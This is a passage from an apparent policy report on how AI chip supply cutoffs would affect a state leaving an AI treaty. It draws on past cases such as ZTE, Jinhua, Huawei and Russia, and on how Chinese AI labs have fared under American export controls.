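Several companies are building plants to close these gaps. Amkor, a packaging company, broke ground in Arizona in October 2025 and plans to start production in early 2028. TSMC says its own Arizona packaging plant will open before 2029. SK Hynix began initial work in Indiana in April 2026 and aims to mass-produce HBM there in the second half of 2028. The U.S. Department of Commerce describes the Indiana project as a memory packaging plant, so it would still need memory dies, most likely from South Korea. A cutoff could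 therefore leave the plant idle even if it opened on time.

Intel could fill the packaging gap sooner. It already does advanced packaging for its own products in New Mexico, and Google has reportedly booked Intel to package more than three million TPUs in 2028. Memory is harder to replace. Engineers could pair American dies with ordinary memory, but those accelerators would sit idle much more of the time while data loads from memory. The United States might therefore make fewer new accelerators in the first year after a cutoff than China, which has spent years preparing for one.

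An American sprint would suffer less from this than a Chinese one. By the rough estimate in an earlier section, the United States would have about 36 million H100e on its territory at the end of 2026. It could lose 9% of its chips every year until the new plants opened and still have several times China's stock. American fabs also depend on ASML for lithography machines and on Tokyo Electron for other tools, so a long cutoff would eventually reduce die production too. Taiwanese engineers might leave TSMC's Arizona fabs immediately.

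### What the other suppliers lack

None of the states that could cut off China or the United States has a complete supply chain either.

| State | What it makes | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| China | 7-nanometre dies, a little HBM, a few DUV machines | Enough HBM, EUV machines, some lithography parts and materials |
| United States | Leading dies, design software, many chipmaking tools | HBM, most advanced packaging, substrates, lithography machines |
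| Taiwan | Most of the world's leading dies, TSMC's packaging, some of Micron's HBM | Lithography machines, design software, most other tools |
| South Korea | Most of the world's HBM, advanced dies at Samsung | Lithography machines, design software |
| Japan | Chipmaking tools and materials, substrates, some of Micron's HBM | Leading dies at scale, EUV machines |
| Netherlands | EUV and DUV lithography machines | Dies, HBM, packaging |

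Taiwan could probably keep making complete accelerators the longest, because it produces leading dies and some HBM and does the packaging domestically. South Korea has similar capabilities, but its fabs make few of today's leading accelerators. Both would depend on the ASML machines they already have. Their engineers would face the same parts shortage as SMIC's, with less practice at working around it. The Netherlands could not make accelerators. It could not even build an EUV machine alone, because the mirrors come from Germany.

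These dependencies are mutual, so a state that supplies the others is less likely to be cut off completely. ASML's machines contain American technology, and the MATCH Act relies on this to claim authority over Dutch exports. If the Netherlands stopped servicing American fabs, Washington could withhold parts ASML needs for its machines. China has less leverage of this kind within chipmaking, though IO+ expects Beijing to retaliate by limiting raw materials.

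### Importers and the time to build a first factory

A state that imports its accelerators could not make new ones if it lost its suppliers, however much it spent. It might build servers, cooling systems and power supplies, but these would only help keep its existing chips running. If it hosts a foreign-owned fab for older chips, it could seize the plant and try to produce a slow accelerator, but it would still need memory, packaging and software for a chip no one had used before.

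American projects show how long a factory takes under much better conditions than a state cut off from supplies would have. Amkor plans to start production at its packaging plant a little over two years after breaking ground. SK Hynix's packaging plant in Indiana will take at least four years from its preliminary funding deal with the American government in August 2024, and about two and a half from the first work on site. Packaging plants are simpler than fabs, and both companies have run them for years, can order machines from anywhere, and have American subsidies.

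An importer after a cutoff would have none of these advantages, so SMIC's experience is a better guide to what it would face. According to Grunewald and Phenicie, SMIC started volume production on a 7-nanometre process in 2023, five years after TSMC, even though it was already an established foundry with foreign machines. A newcomer without such machines would first have to build its own lithography, etching and inspection industries. China has spent many billions of dollars on doing so, yet the research firm Bernstein, cited by Soha, forecasts that Chinese suppliers will have only about half of their home market for chipmaking equipment in 2028. More than a decade seems a reasonable guess for how long a smaller country would need, and its original chips would be mostly worn out by then.

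A state that imports its chips could shorten the wait by building a fab before it left the treaty. But it would need many foreign machines, years of help from the vendors' engineers and a steady supply of materials, and other members would notice all of these. Even with a finished fab, it would be as short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as China is, unless it had stockpiled a lot before the cutoff.

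## Past cutoffs of companies and countries

Forecasts of how long a fab or a stock of chips would last after a cutoff are mostly based on calculation. But several companies and one large country have lost foreign suppliers they depended on. Some stopped work within a month, while others have kept going for years.

### ZTE stops in 24 days

In 2018 ZTE was China's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment and also sold phones. On 15 April the American government banned American firms from supplying it. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018), ZTE had violated sanctions on Iran and North Korea, settled the case in 2017, and then lied about disciplining the employees responsible, who had instead received bonuses.

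ZTE needed American parts, including Qualcomm's processors and Lumentum's optical chips, for most of its products. It generally stocked about a twelfth of a year's chip purchases, which Asia Times (2018) estimated would last for one month of production, or two months with the parts its agents held. The one-month estimate was closer, as ZTE's *Inside Information Announcement* (2018) reported that the company's main operations had ceased by 9 May, 24 days after the ban, although it still had enough cash. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that ZTE had essentially run out of inventory.

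A month's stock can easily run out in less than a month, because a phone cannot ship with even one chip missing. ZTE also had some warning of the ban. Its 2017 settlement included a suspended seven-year ban that officials could activate if ZTE broke the terms, so the company had 13 months to build up a reserve, but it seems to have kept only its ordinary stock.

The department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE had paid a $1 billion penalty, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and senior managers, and accepted, for ten years, a compliance team chosen by American officials. Barrett (2018) reports in *Embattled ZTE Is Back on Track, But Its Core Problem Remains* that production was back to normal in August. ZTE could restart quickly because its factories and staff were intact, but it still depended on the same foreign parts.

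ZTE needed a steady supply of chips because it built them into the phones and switches it sold. An AI laboratory keeps its chips in a data centre, so a cutoff would not stop it in the same way. A closer parallel to ZTE is a plant that finishes AI accelerators using imported memory. If it had only a month's supply of memory in stock, it would probably stop about as fast as ZTE did.

### Jinhua and the missing engineers

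Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory company, lost its suppliers before it began full-scale production. Backed by the local government, it had spent $6 billion on a plant for DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. In October 2018 its pilot line was producing 5,000 usable wafers a month, and it was months away from producing about 60,000 a month, according to Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018).

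American export restrictions on Jinhua took effect on 30 October. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018) justifies them on the grounds that the new plant's output, probably based on American technology, threatened the long-term viability of American suppliers. Applied Materials' staff left Jinhua that day. KLA and Lam Research also recalled their engineers, and ASML's engineers left within days, abandoning work on a second production line. Jinhua's employees often found out only after the engineers had gone.

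UMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker that was developing Jinhua's memory technology, also suspended its work on 31 October. UMC had sent roughly 300 engineers, and more than 200 of them later returned to Taiwan, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban*. The Chinese toolmaker NAURA kept delivering equipment, and Jinhua looked for more in Japan and South Korea, but it had no replacement for ASML's lithography machines.

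Bloomberg's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges* reports that an American judge cleared Jinhua of criminal charges more than five years after the restrictions began, which was much too late to help the company. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Chinese DRAM maker CXMT only one to achieve mass production*, CXMT is widely regarded as the only Chinese company to have mass-produced DRAM, so Jinhua presumably never did.

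CXMT is a useful comparison for Jinhua because both companies started in 2016 and were central to China's plans for its own memory industry. In November 2018, analysts at Samsung Securities wrote that most market watchers expected both to fail. CXMT avoided the restrictions imposed on Jinhua and could keep buying foreign tools, and its revenue was 32 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025. The cutoff very likely contributed to the difference in their results, but comparing only two companies cannot show how much, particularly since Jinhua also lost its research partner.

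ChinaTalk's view that Chinese fabs could hire the toolmakers' local engineers looks more plausible for SMIC than for a plant like Jinhua's. SMIC already had working processes and experienced staff when American toolmakers stopped servicing its advanced fabs. Jinhua was still learning to make its product, and many of its experts could go home to Taiwan. A state whose fab was only half-finished when it left a treaty would probably be unable to get it into production.

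### Huawei's stockpile

Huawei had seen ZTE collapse and prepared for something similar. In May 2019 the United States began requiring American companies to get licences to supply Huawei. That year Huawei's stock of chips and other components grew by 73% to 167.4 billion yuan ($23.5 billion), while its revenue grew by 19%, according to Caixin's *Huawei Has a Sanction-Proof Pile of Processors, but They Won’t Last Long* (2020). The increase in stock was worth about $10 billion, enough to buy roughly 320,000 H100s at their 2025 price.

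On 15 May 2020 the United States extended the rule to foreign factories that used American equipment. TSMC, which made nearly all the chips Huawei designed, could take no new orders from Huawei but had 120 days to deliver existing ones. In *Huawei Focuses on Semiconductor Stockpiling During US Sanctions Grace Period*, Park cites Taiwanese reports that Huawei had placed a $700 million order with TSMC just before the United States announced the extension.

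The grace period lasted about four months, which is the notice Finke recommends for a treaty and just long enough to make an accelerator. Fortune (2021) reports that Huawei's rush to stockpile chips cut its cash flow by 61.5%, to $5.4 billion.

TSMC stopped producing chips for Huawei on 15 September 2020. In an interview published that month, *‘A real uphill battle’* (Chan, 2020), Paul Triolo, then at the consultancy Eurasia Group, said he expected Huawei's advanced phone chips to run out early in 2021. He expected its chips for 5G base stations to last somewhat longer, because Huawei made far fewer base stations than phones. Fortune (2020) reported that the research firm Counterpoint expected the phone chips to last until March or April 2021.

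Huawei's stock of phone processors had run out by the third quarter of 2022, according to Counterpoint findings cited by Asia Times. That was about two years after TSMC's last deliveries, and the stock had lasted more than three times as long as Counterpoint had forecast. Counterpoint may have underestimated the stock, but Huawei also used it much more slowly. In November 2020 it sold its Honor phone brand so that Honor could buy foreign chips again. Huawei's share of the world market for phone processors fell from 16% in the second quarter of 2020 to 3% a year later.

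The cutoff reduced Huawei's sales. Its consumer business shrank by half in 2021 and its total revenue fell by 29%, according to TechNode (2022), while sales to telecoms carriers fell by only 7%, roughly the pattern Triolo had expected. The company could still afford to look for a replacement. It spent 142.7 billion yuan on research and development in 2021, or 22.4% of revenue, the highest share in ten years, according to its annual report.

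In August 2023 Huawei started selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC (Reuters, *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough*, 2023). TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* confirms that SMIC made the processor without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Triolo's 2020 prediction that no domestic champion would come to Huawei's rescue on chips had held for almost three years.

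Huawei's recovery was also more limited than the headlines suggested. Yole Group's *Huawei Mate 60 Pro* estimates that Huawei shipped 43 million phones in 2023. It shipped about 240 million in 2019, according to Huawei's Richard Yu in Fortune (2020). SMIC made the new processor with foreign machines it already had. In the year after the old stock ran out and before the new chip arrived, Huawei could still buy slower processors for 4G phones from Qualcomm, because the restrictions did not cover them.

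Three years is therefore a fair first guess for how long a partial producer would need to replace a lost foundry with a domestic one, provided the domestic foundry already exists and keeps its machines. Huawei has since begun making Ascend accelerators at SMIC in large numbers, and memory is now the tighter limit on production.

### Russia's imports through third countries

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a coalition led by the EU, the United States, Britain and Japan restricted exports of 50 types of goods that Russia needs for its weapons, from integrated circuits to machine tools. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) estimates the effect from the export records of Russia's trading partners, because Russia stopped publishing detailed figures. The value of these imports fell by more than half for an extended period and has not returned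 to its pre-war level. China's share of them rose from 25–30% to 75–85%.

Russia seems to have done better with chips alone. *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?* uses Russian customs data, which include sales that exporters do not report, and puts imports of the most sensitive chips at about $200 million a month in mid-2023, up from between $50 million and $150 million in early 2020 and 2021. But prices also rose, from $1,411 per kilogram of chips in 2021 to $2,730 in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nearly 90% of chips used in Russia come from China*. At the 2021 price, the $200 million of chips would have cost about $103 million, which is in the middle of the pre-war range. Price per kilogram is a crude measure, since Russia may have switched to more expensive types, but the figures suggest that it was getting roughly its usual supply at nearly twice the cost.

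The premium varied a lot between suppliers. In 2025 Russia paid China about four times what China's other customers paid for the restricted goods, a premium of about 300%. Across all of Russia's suppliers, the average premium over world prices was below 50% for most of the war. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that such results depend heavily on how one handles outliers and adds up different products. Still, the premium of nearly 300% that Russia paid China for computer-controlled machine tools makes sense, because Russia badly needed them and had almost nowhere else to buy them. They were the only group of restricted goods whose imports rose above the pre-war level.

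Two studies of wider trade found similar effects. Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) calculate in *Working Around Sanctions* that countries that had not joined the sanctions fully replaced two-thirds of the strategic products Russia had lost, and that Russian import prices rose 15.7% between the first and second quarters of 2022. The Bank of Finland reports sharp price rises for some Chinese and Turkish exports to Russia.

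Much of what arrived was probably still made by coalition companies. Risinger and Hilgenstock found that Hong Kong had taken over the coalition's sales of processors and some other integrated circuits, which suggests that traders there were reselling the same products. The Moscow Times (2023) reports that the Russian outlet Vyorstka found hundreds of companies supplying chips with military uses, mostly from China and Hong Kong.

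A smuggling route carrying $200 million of goods a month would supply about 77,000 H100s a year at $31,000 each, or 19,000 at four times that price. That many chips would matter to a small importer but would hardly change the position of China or the United States. Accelerators are also harder to divert than the cheap, widely sold chips in missiles, because few companies make them and few customers order thousands. Above all, Russia bordered China, a huge industrial economy that had not joined the sanctions. A state that left a treaty including both China and the United States would have no comparable supplier.

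### Russian processors and AI computing

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Russian companies Baikal Electronics and MCST, the designer of the Elbrus series, sold their own processors to domestic buyers, including for use in government computers. TSMC made these processors in Taiwan, and when it stopped supplying Russia in 2022, the two companies had no way to produce their designs. Russia's most advanced commercial chipmaker, Mikron, worked at about 90 nanometres, while Baikal's main desktop processor needed a 28-nanometre process, three generations newer.

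Even packaging was difficult in Russia. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in 2024 that about half of the Baikal processors packaged there were defective. Huawei and Baikal both lost access to TSMC, but Huawei could turn to SMIC, and no Russian foundry was nearly as capable.

Russia's AI laboratories had bought their chips ready-made. At the start of the war, Yandex, the country's largest internet company, had three supercomputers with a total of about 3,800 Nvidia A100s, or roughly 1,200 H100e. Nvidia stopped shipments to Russia in March 2022 and closed its Russian business that October. The existing machines kept working, and in June 2022 Yandex published YaLM, a language model with 100 billion parameters that it had trained on 800 A100s for 65 days.

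New chips have reached Russia since then, though nobody has a reliable total. In 2024 the press reported Indian trade data showing that a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai had exported 1,111 Dell servers to Russia between April and August, for about $300 million. This type of server can hold eight top-end accelerators. If all of them were full of H100s, the shipments contained nearly 8,900 chips, with about seven times the computing power of Yandex's three supercomputers. The buyers would then have paid about $34,000 per chip, which may be very little above the normal price.

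Russian companies also started to save computation by building on foreign models. Yandex trained YandexGPT 5 Pro, released in 2025, from the published weights of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. This let Yandex keep improving its products with a small stock of chips, but a laboratory cannot use this method to get ahead of the models it copies. It is unclear how much the cutoff itself slowed Russian AI, because Russia was already far behind in 2022 and many of its engineers left that year.

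### Aircraft and spare parts

Russian airlines resemble an importer of AI chips more closely than ZTE or Huawei does, because they keep each expensive machine in use for years. In early March 2022 Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying parts and technical support. Foreign leasing companies demanded their aircraft back, but the Russian government let the airlines register the planes in Russia, and the airlines kept more than 400 of them. A state that seized foreign-owned data centres would be doing much the same thing.

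By the summer of 2022, Russian airlines had started to strip some aircraft for parts, including a nearly new Airbus A350. They also got parts through smuggling. Customs records show that at least $1.2 billion worth of aircraft parts reached them between May 2022 and June 2023, and Vyorstka listed an Airbus jet engine among the things that Russians could still import. Russian airlines carried about 111 million passengers in 2021, about 95 million in 2022, and about 112 million in 2024.

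So a large stock of foreign machines can keep working for several years without their makers' help. But traffic could have recovered even if the fleet was in worse condition than before, because airlines can fly the remaining aircraft more often, fill more of the seats and postpone maintenance, though postponing it causes problems later. A data centre that already runs its best chips around the clock has less room for such measures.

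### Losing the cloud overnight

American cloud companies left Russia slowly. Amazon and Microsoft stopped taking new Russian customers in March 2022, but many existing business customers kept their access until March 2024. That month, an EU ban on supplying business-management and design software took effect, and Microsoft began to suspend their accounts. Those customers had two years to move to Yandex or another domestic provider.

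On 22 July 2025, Microsoft suspended its services to the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy, four days after the EU sanctioned the company. Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, owns 49% of Nayara. Employees lost their email, their Teams accounts and access to company data, although Nayara had paid for its licences and neither India nor the United States had ordered the suspension. Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court and moved its email to an Indian provider, Rediff. Microsoft had restored the services by 30 July.

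The refinery kept running, though Nayara reduced its output because the sanctions made it harder to ship its fuel. Losing email was a serious inconvenience, but the company's main equipment stood on its own land. A laboratory that rented its accelerators from an American company would lose them in the same few minutes, and no local provider could replace tens of thousands of them in a week.

Microsoft also acted on the law of a place where neither it nor its customer was headquartered. Large companies often go further than sanctions require because they would rather lose one customer than risk a penalty. After a state leaves the treaty, some cloud providers might therefore close accounts before their own governments agree on a cutoff.

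### Targets that hit back

China reversed several cutoffs in 2025 by stopping supplies that its opponents needed. On 4 April, after the United States raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements and magnets containing them. These magnets are used in electric motors, and China makes about 90% of the world's supply. In May, its magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford had to close its Chicago plant for a week.

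In late May the United States told the leading suppliers of chip-design software to stop selling to China. It lifted the restriction in early July, less than six weeks later, as part of a deal in which China agreed to approve more rare-earth exports. In mid-July it also agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of H20 chips to China, which it had blocked in April. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said that the H20 was part of the deal over rare-earth magnets. Other officials gave different reasons, such as keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology, so the magnets may not have been the only reason.

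The United States and China tightened their export controls again that autumn. On 29 September the United States extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms it had already blacklisted. On 9 October China announced much wider rare-earth controls, some of which would have applied to goods made outside China with only traces of Chinese material. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met on 30 October, each side suspended its new rules for a year.

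Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use by the hundred in every vehicle. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took control of important company decisions because it feared Wingtech was moving technology and production out of Europe. On 4 October China blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packaged about 70% of the company's chips. About three and a half weeks later, Honda stopped production at a Mexican factory. China began allowing exports for civilian use again in November, and on 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order.

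Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe and packaged most of its chips, which cost a few cents each, in China. In late October its Dutch managers stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, and the Chinese plant began to run short. Each half of the company could halt the other's production, and the two were still in dispute at the end of the year.

Such leverage got China back design software and a deliberately weakened accelerator, but not EUV machines or Nvidia's best chips. It may also work less well against a treaty coalition that believes the leaver's project could kill everyone than in a trade dispute, where giving way costs money. Still, members would have to keep the cutoff going while their own factories closed, and in 2025 governments backed down within weeks or a few months. China or the United States could probably make a cutoff very painful for the other members, but most importers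 could not unless they controlled something like a vital mineral.

Jinhua's workers had hoped for political help in 2018. "Only Xi Jinping and Donald Trump can save us now," one engineer told Bloomberg. ZTE had got its reprieve after Xi asked Trump for one, but Jinhua was a much smaller company that had not yet sold anything important.

### What set survival time

| Target | Supply stopped | Warning | Stock | What happened |
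|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE | April 2018 | 13 months | About one month of parts | Main business halted after 24 days; ban lifted in July |
| Jinhua | October 2018 | Little | A pilot line | Engineers left within days; apparently no mass production |
| Huawei phones | September 2020 | 16 months | Two years of phone chips, at falling sales | Domestic replacement after almost three years |
| Russian airlines | March 2022 | Days | More than 400 leased jets | Stripping began within months; traffic recovered by 2024 |
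| Ford | April 2025 | None | A few weeks of magnets | Plant closed for a week in May |
| Nayara | July 2025 | Four days | No backup service | Access restored after eight days |

Advance warning helped only when the target spent money preparing for the cutoff. ZTE and Huawei both had more than a year's warning, but only Huawei bought far more parts than it needed. A state that planned to leave a treaty would have even better warning, because it would choose the date. It might not be able to take full advantage of this, since high-bandwidth memory and the best accelerators are scarce, and an unusually large order could alert the other members. Huawei's stockpile, for example, was visible in its accounts well before the United States cut off its access to TSMC.

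Huawei made its phone chips last by selling fewer phones. A state with a stockpile of processor dies could likewise finish fewer accelerators, but that would defeat the purpose of a sprint. In this respect, installed accelerators are more like the Russian aircraft, because using them harder now causes some extra wear but otherwise takes little away from later use.

Domestic substitutes came late even in the best case. Huawei had money and a skilled design team, and SMIC was already an experienced foundry, yet the new processor took almost three years. Russia had designs and an urgent military need but no suitable foundry, and it relied on imports. These two cases support the view that a partial producer could recover some of its supply during a long sprint but an importer could not.

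Countries' ability to get around a cutoff or bargain their way out of it depended more on politics than on engineering. Russia got chips because China and Hong Kong let traders sell them, and China regained access to design software because American carmakers needed its magnets. A small state facing a united coalition would have neither option. A large state could expect the coalition to weaken, perhaps before its own stocks ran low.

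None of these cutoffs was complete. Huawei kept access to 4G chips, Russia could still buy from China, and Jinhua still had a Chinese toolmaker. A state that lost all its supplies at once might therefore not last as long as they did. But most of the targets were companies that had to stay solvent, and ZTE accepted the American terms in June 2018 because it had almost no business left. A government might last longer, because it could keep training AI at a loss for years and take chips from its own companies by law.

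The most important difference between these cases and an AI programme is the need for growth. A Russian airline does well if it carries as many passengers as before the cutoff, so a fleet of constant size is enough. To keep up the recent fivefold yearly growth in training computation, an AI programme would need 25 times as much after two years. Two years after its own cutoff, even Huawei was using up the last of its phone chips, despite all its preparation.

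## Chinese AI laboratories under chip export controls

Chinese AI laboratories have worked under American export controls since October 2022 and have kept releasing better models. Of all AI developers, they have come closest to the position of a state that leaves an AI treaty, but the controls reduced and redirected their chip supply without cutting it off. They could also learn from stronger American models throughout this period.

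### What the United States barred and what it left open

The first rules, issued on 7 October 2022, restricted chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia kept the arithmetic speed, slowed the links between chips, and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800. Chinese companies bought about 790,000 of them before the United States stopped the sales, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. New rules in October 2023 replaced the limit on link speed with one on performance density, a measure of arithmetic speed relative to chip size. They also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to make resale to China harder, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Nvidia then designed the much slower H20 to comply with the new rules.

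| Date | American action | What Chinese laboratories could still get |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted A100s, H100s and advanced chipmaking tools | A800s and H800s |
| October 2023 | Restricted A800s, H800s and more chipmaking tools | H20s and imported HBM |
| December 2024 | Restricted HBM sold separately | HBM already built into H20s |
| April 2025 | Blocked H20s, then relented in July | Rented chips abroad, Huawei chips |
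| By April 2026 | Allowed H200 sales with a 25% tariff | H200s on paper, though few arrived |
| November 2026 | Restricted large rentals abroad and chip exports to five more countries | Chips already in China, small rentals, Huawei chips |

Smuggled chips added to the supply throughout. Chinese laboratories could also still rent chips abroad in most cases, although in May 2025 American officials warned that training models for Chinese companies could indicate prohibited military uses. That month, the officials also stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

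The November 2026 rule had effects within days. Besides restricting rentals, it requires licences to ship certain advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for qualifying American companies. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers to the four Asian countries, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Data centres in the region soon had computing capacity they could not rent out, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

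### How far behind the Chinese models are

A lag in months usually means the time since an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months on this measure since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one number.

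Progress was uneven within that period. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 in July 2025, and three leading Chinese models released between September and December (Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2) scored between 144.6 and 145.3. Over the same months, the American record rose from 147.4 to 154.0. Most of these scores are uncertain by about three points either way, so the Chinese models may have improved a little, but they clearly gained less than the American ones.

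The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing body, also saw slow progress that autumn. It found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model so far but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1.

CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, to be about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5 from eight months earlier. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 had more than ten times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. CAISI's method can compare models that were tested on different questions. It gives each model a capability θ and each question a difficulty δ, assumes that the model answers correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), and finds the values that best fit all the results.

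DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models only two months old. These results differed from CAISI's largely because of the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems, close to GPT-5.5's 100%, but on a private test of rewriting programs in another language it scored only 44%, compared with GPT-5.5's 78%. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results, and private questions give a fairer comparison because a developer cannot have trained on them.

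The next major Chinese release, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (also called Zhipu), did better. CAISI (2026) rated it as similar to GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 matched American models four months older on short cyberattack tasks and nearly seven months older on a long simulated attack. Models released from January to September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months.

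| Chinese model | What the tests covered | Comparable American model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five fields, including mathematics and software | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General capabilities | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Long simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 |

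UK AISI warned that its result did not show whether Chinese developers could match the large jump in cyber skills that two American models had made in April 2026. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, did not match that jump. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. On another test, K3 failed to take full control of a target program in any of 41 attempts, while the best American models succeeded in about 20. But Moonshot's own tests put K3 ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

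Analysts disagree about whether the overall gap between Chinese and American models is growing. CAISI's trend lines show it widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that an independent index from Artificial Analysis showed it roughly constant. Bloomberg Intelligence found that it had almost closed. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, 3% below Anthropic's 83.4. On the Artificial Analysis index in November, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65, a gap of 28%. LiveBench may be too easy to separate the best models. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in ways that hurt Chinese models slightly, so its figures don't give a clean trend either.

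By late November, Tom's Hardware put the possible lag at up to nine months. Even a short lag can take a lot of work to close. Since January 2026, the best models with publicly released weights have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI, but the gap in score was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI took roughly eight months to close. A withdrawing state would have to close that gap with whatever chips it had left.

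### DeepSeek's cheap training run

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-known example of training under the controls. According to DeepSeek's technical report, training the final version took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours, worth about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. The company used 2,048 chips, so the run took a little under two months.

V3 uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) are used for each token of text. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so training on 14.8 trillion tokens required about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would have needed 18 times as many. DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, compressed the data that the model keeps in memory while reading, and kept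 chips calculating while they exchanged results. This overlap helped most with the H800's slow links.

DeepSeek's chips ran at only about a sixth of their peak 8-bit speed. The calculations for the MIRI treaty draft assumed half of peak speed. At DeepSeek's rate, a state with 100,000 H100s that left the treaty would pass the draft's training limit in about eight hours instead of three.

The $5.6 million leaves out earlier research and trial runs. If V3's final run took up the same share of research computing as those at Z.ai and MiniMax, computing for the whole project would have cost about $25 million to $45 million. The project would still have been cheap, but it would have required access to several times as much computing as the $5.6 million covers.

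DeepSeek's R1, which builds on V3, scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index than xAI's Grok 3, which came out a month later and used nearly 90 times as much training computation. But a chip shortage wasn't necessary for this efficiency, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, got about the same score with only slightly more computation than R1. The computation estimates also leave out what went into any stronger model whose answers a developer used as training data.

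American chip export controls seem to have hurt Chinese AI research more than they have hurt any single training run. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that a shortage of computing power leaves Chinese researchers less free to try new ideas and makes it harder for Chinese labs to attract people working in the United States.

### Training abroad and on Huawei chips

Moonshot has avoided the domestic shortage by giving priority to overseas providers when it rented chips for training. It released major versions of Kimi in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that the computing available in China could not replace what Moonshot rented abroad. The same person expected Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027, according to The Business Times. Moonshot has also looked for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

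Without overseas computing, Moonshot might release models only half as often. If each release still brought the usual improvement, the pace of improvement would halve, which would count as a stall if the threshold were set at that level. But Moonshot might also make each release bigger.

Moving a large training run to Huawei's Ascend chips has proved difficult. In August 2025 DeepSeek delayed a model after failing to train it on them, although government officials had encouraged the company to use Huawei's technology, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). By late 2026 DeepSeek was moving its programming libraries from Nvidia's software to Huawei's, and Z.ai was also working with Huawei on Ascend systems. Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on domestic chips, which would be a major success if true.

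Huawei's new chips remain far behind Nvidia's. The forthcoming Ascend 950DT is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 at 8-bit arithmetic. According to figures in Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Rubin R200 is more than 17 times as fast as the 950DT at 4-bit arithmetic and has about five times the memory speed. Paul Triolo, now at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told Lin that 2027 would be critical for finding out whether Huawei-based systems can run reliably for long periods. A partial producer that answered this question before leaving a treaty would avoid spending the first months of its sprint on it.

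### Learning from stronger models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a better one. The better model's answers show how to solve a problem, so a developer who trains on them can skip much of the trial and error needed to find a good method.

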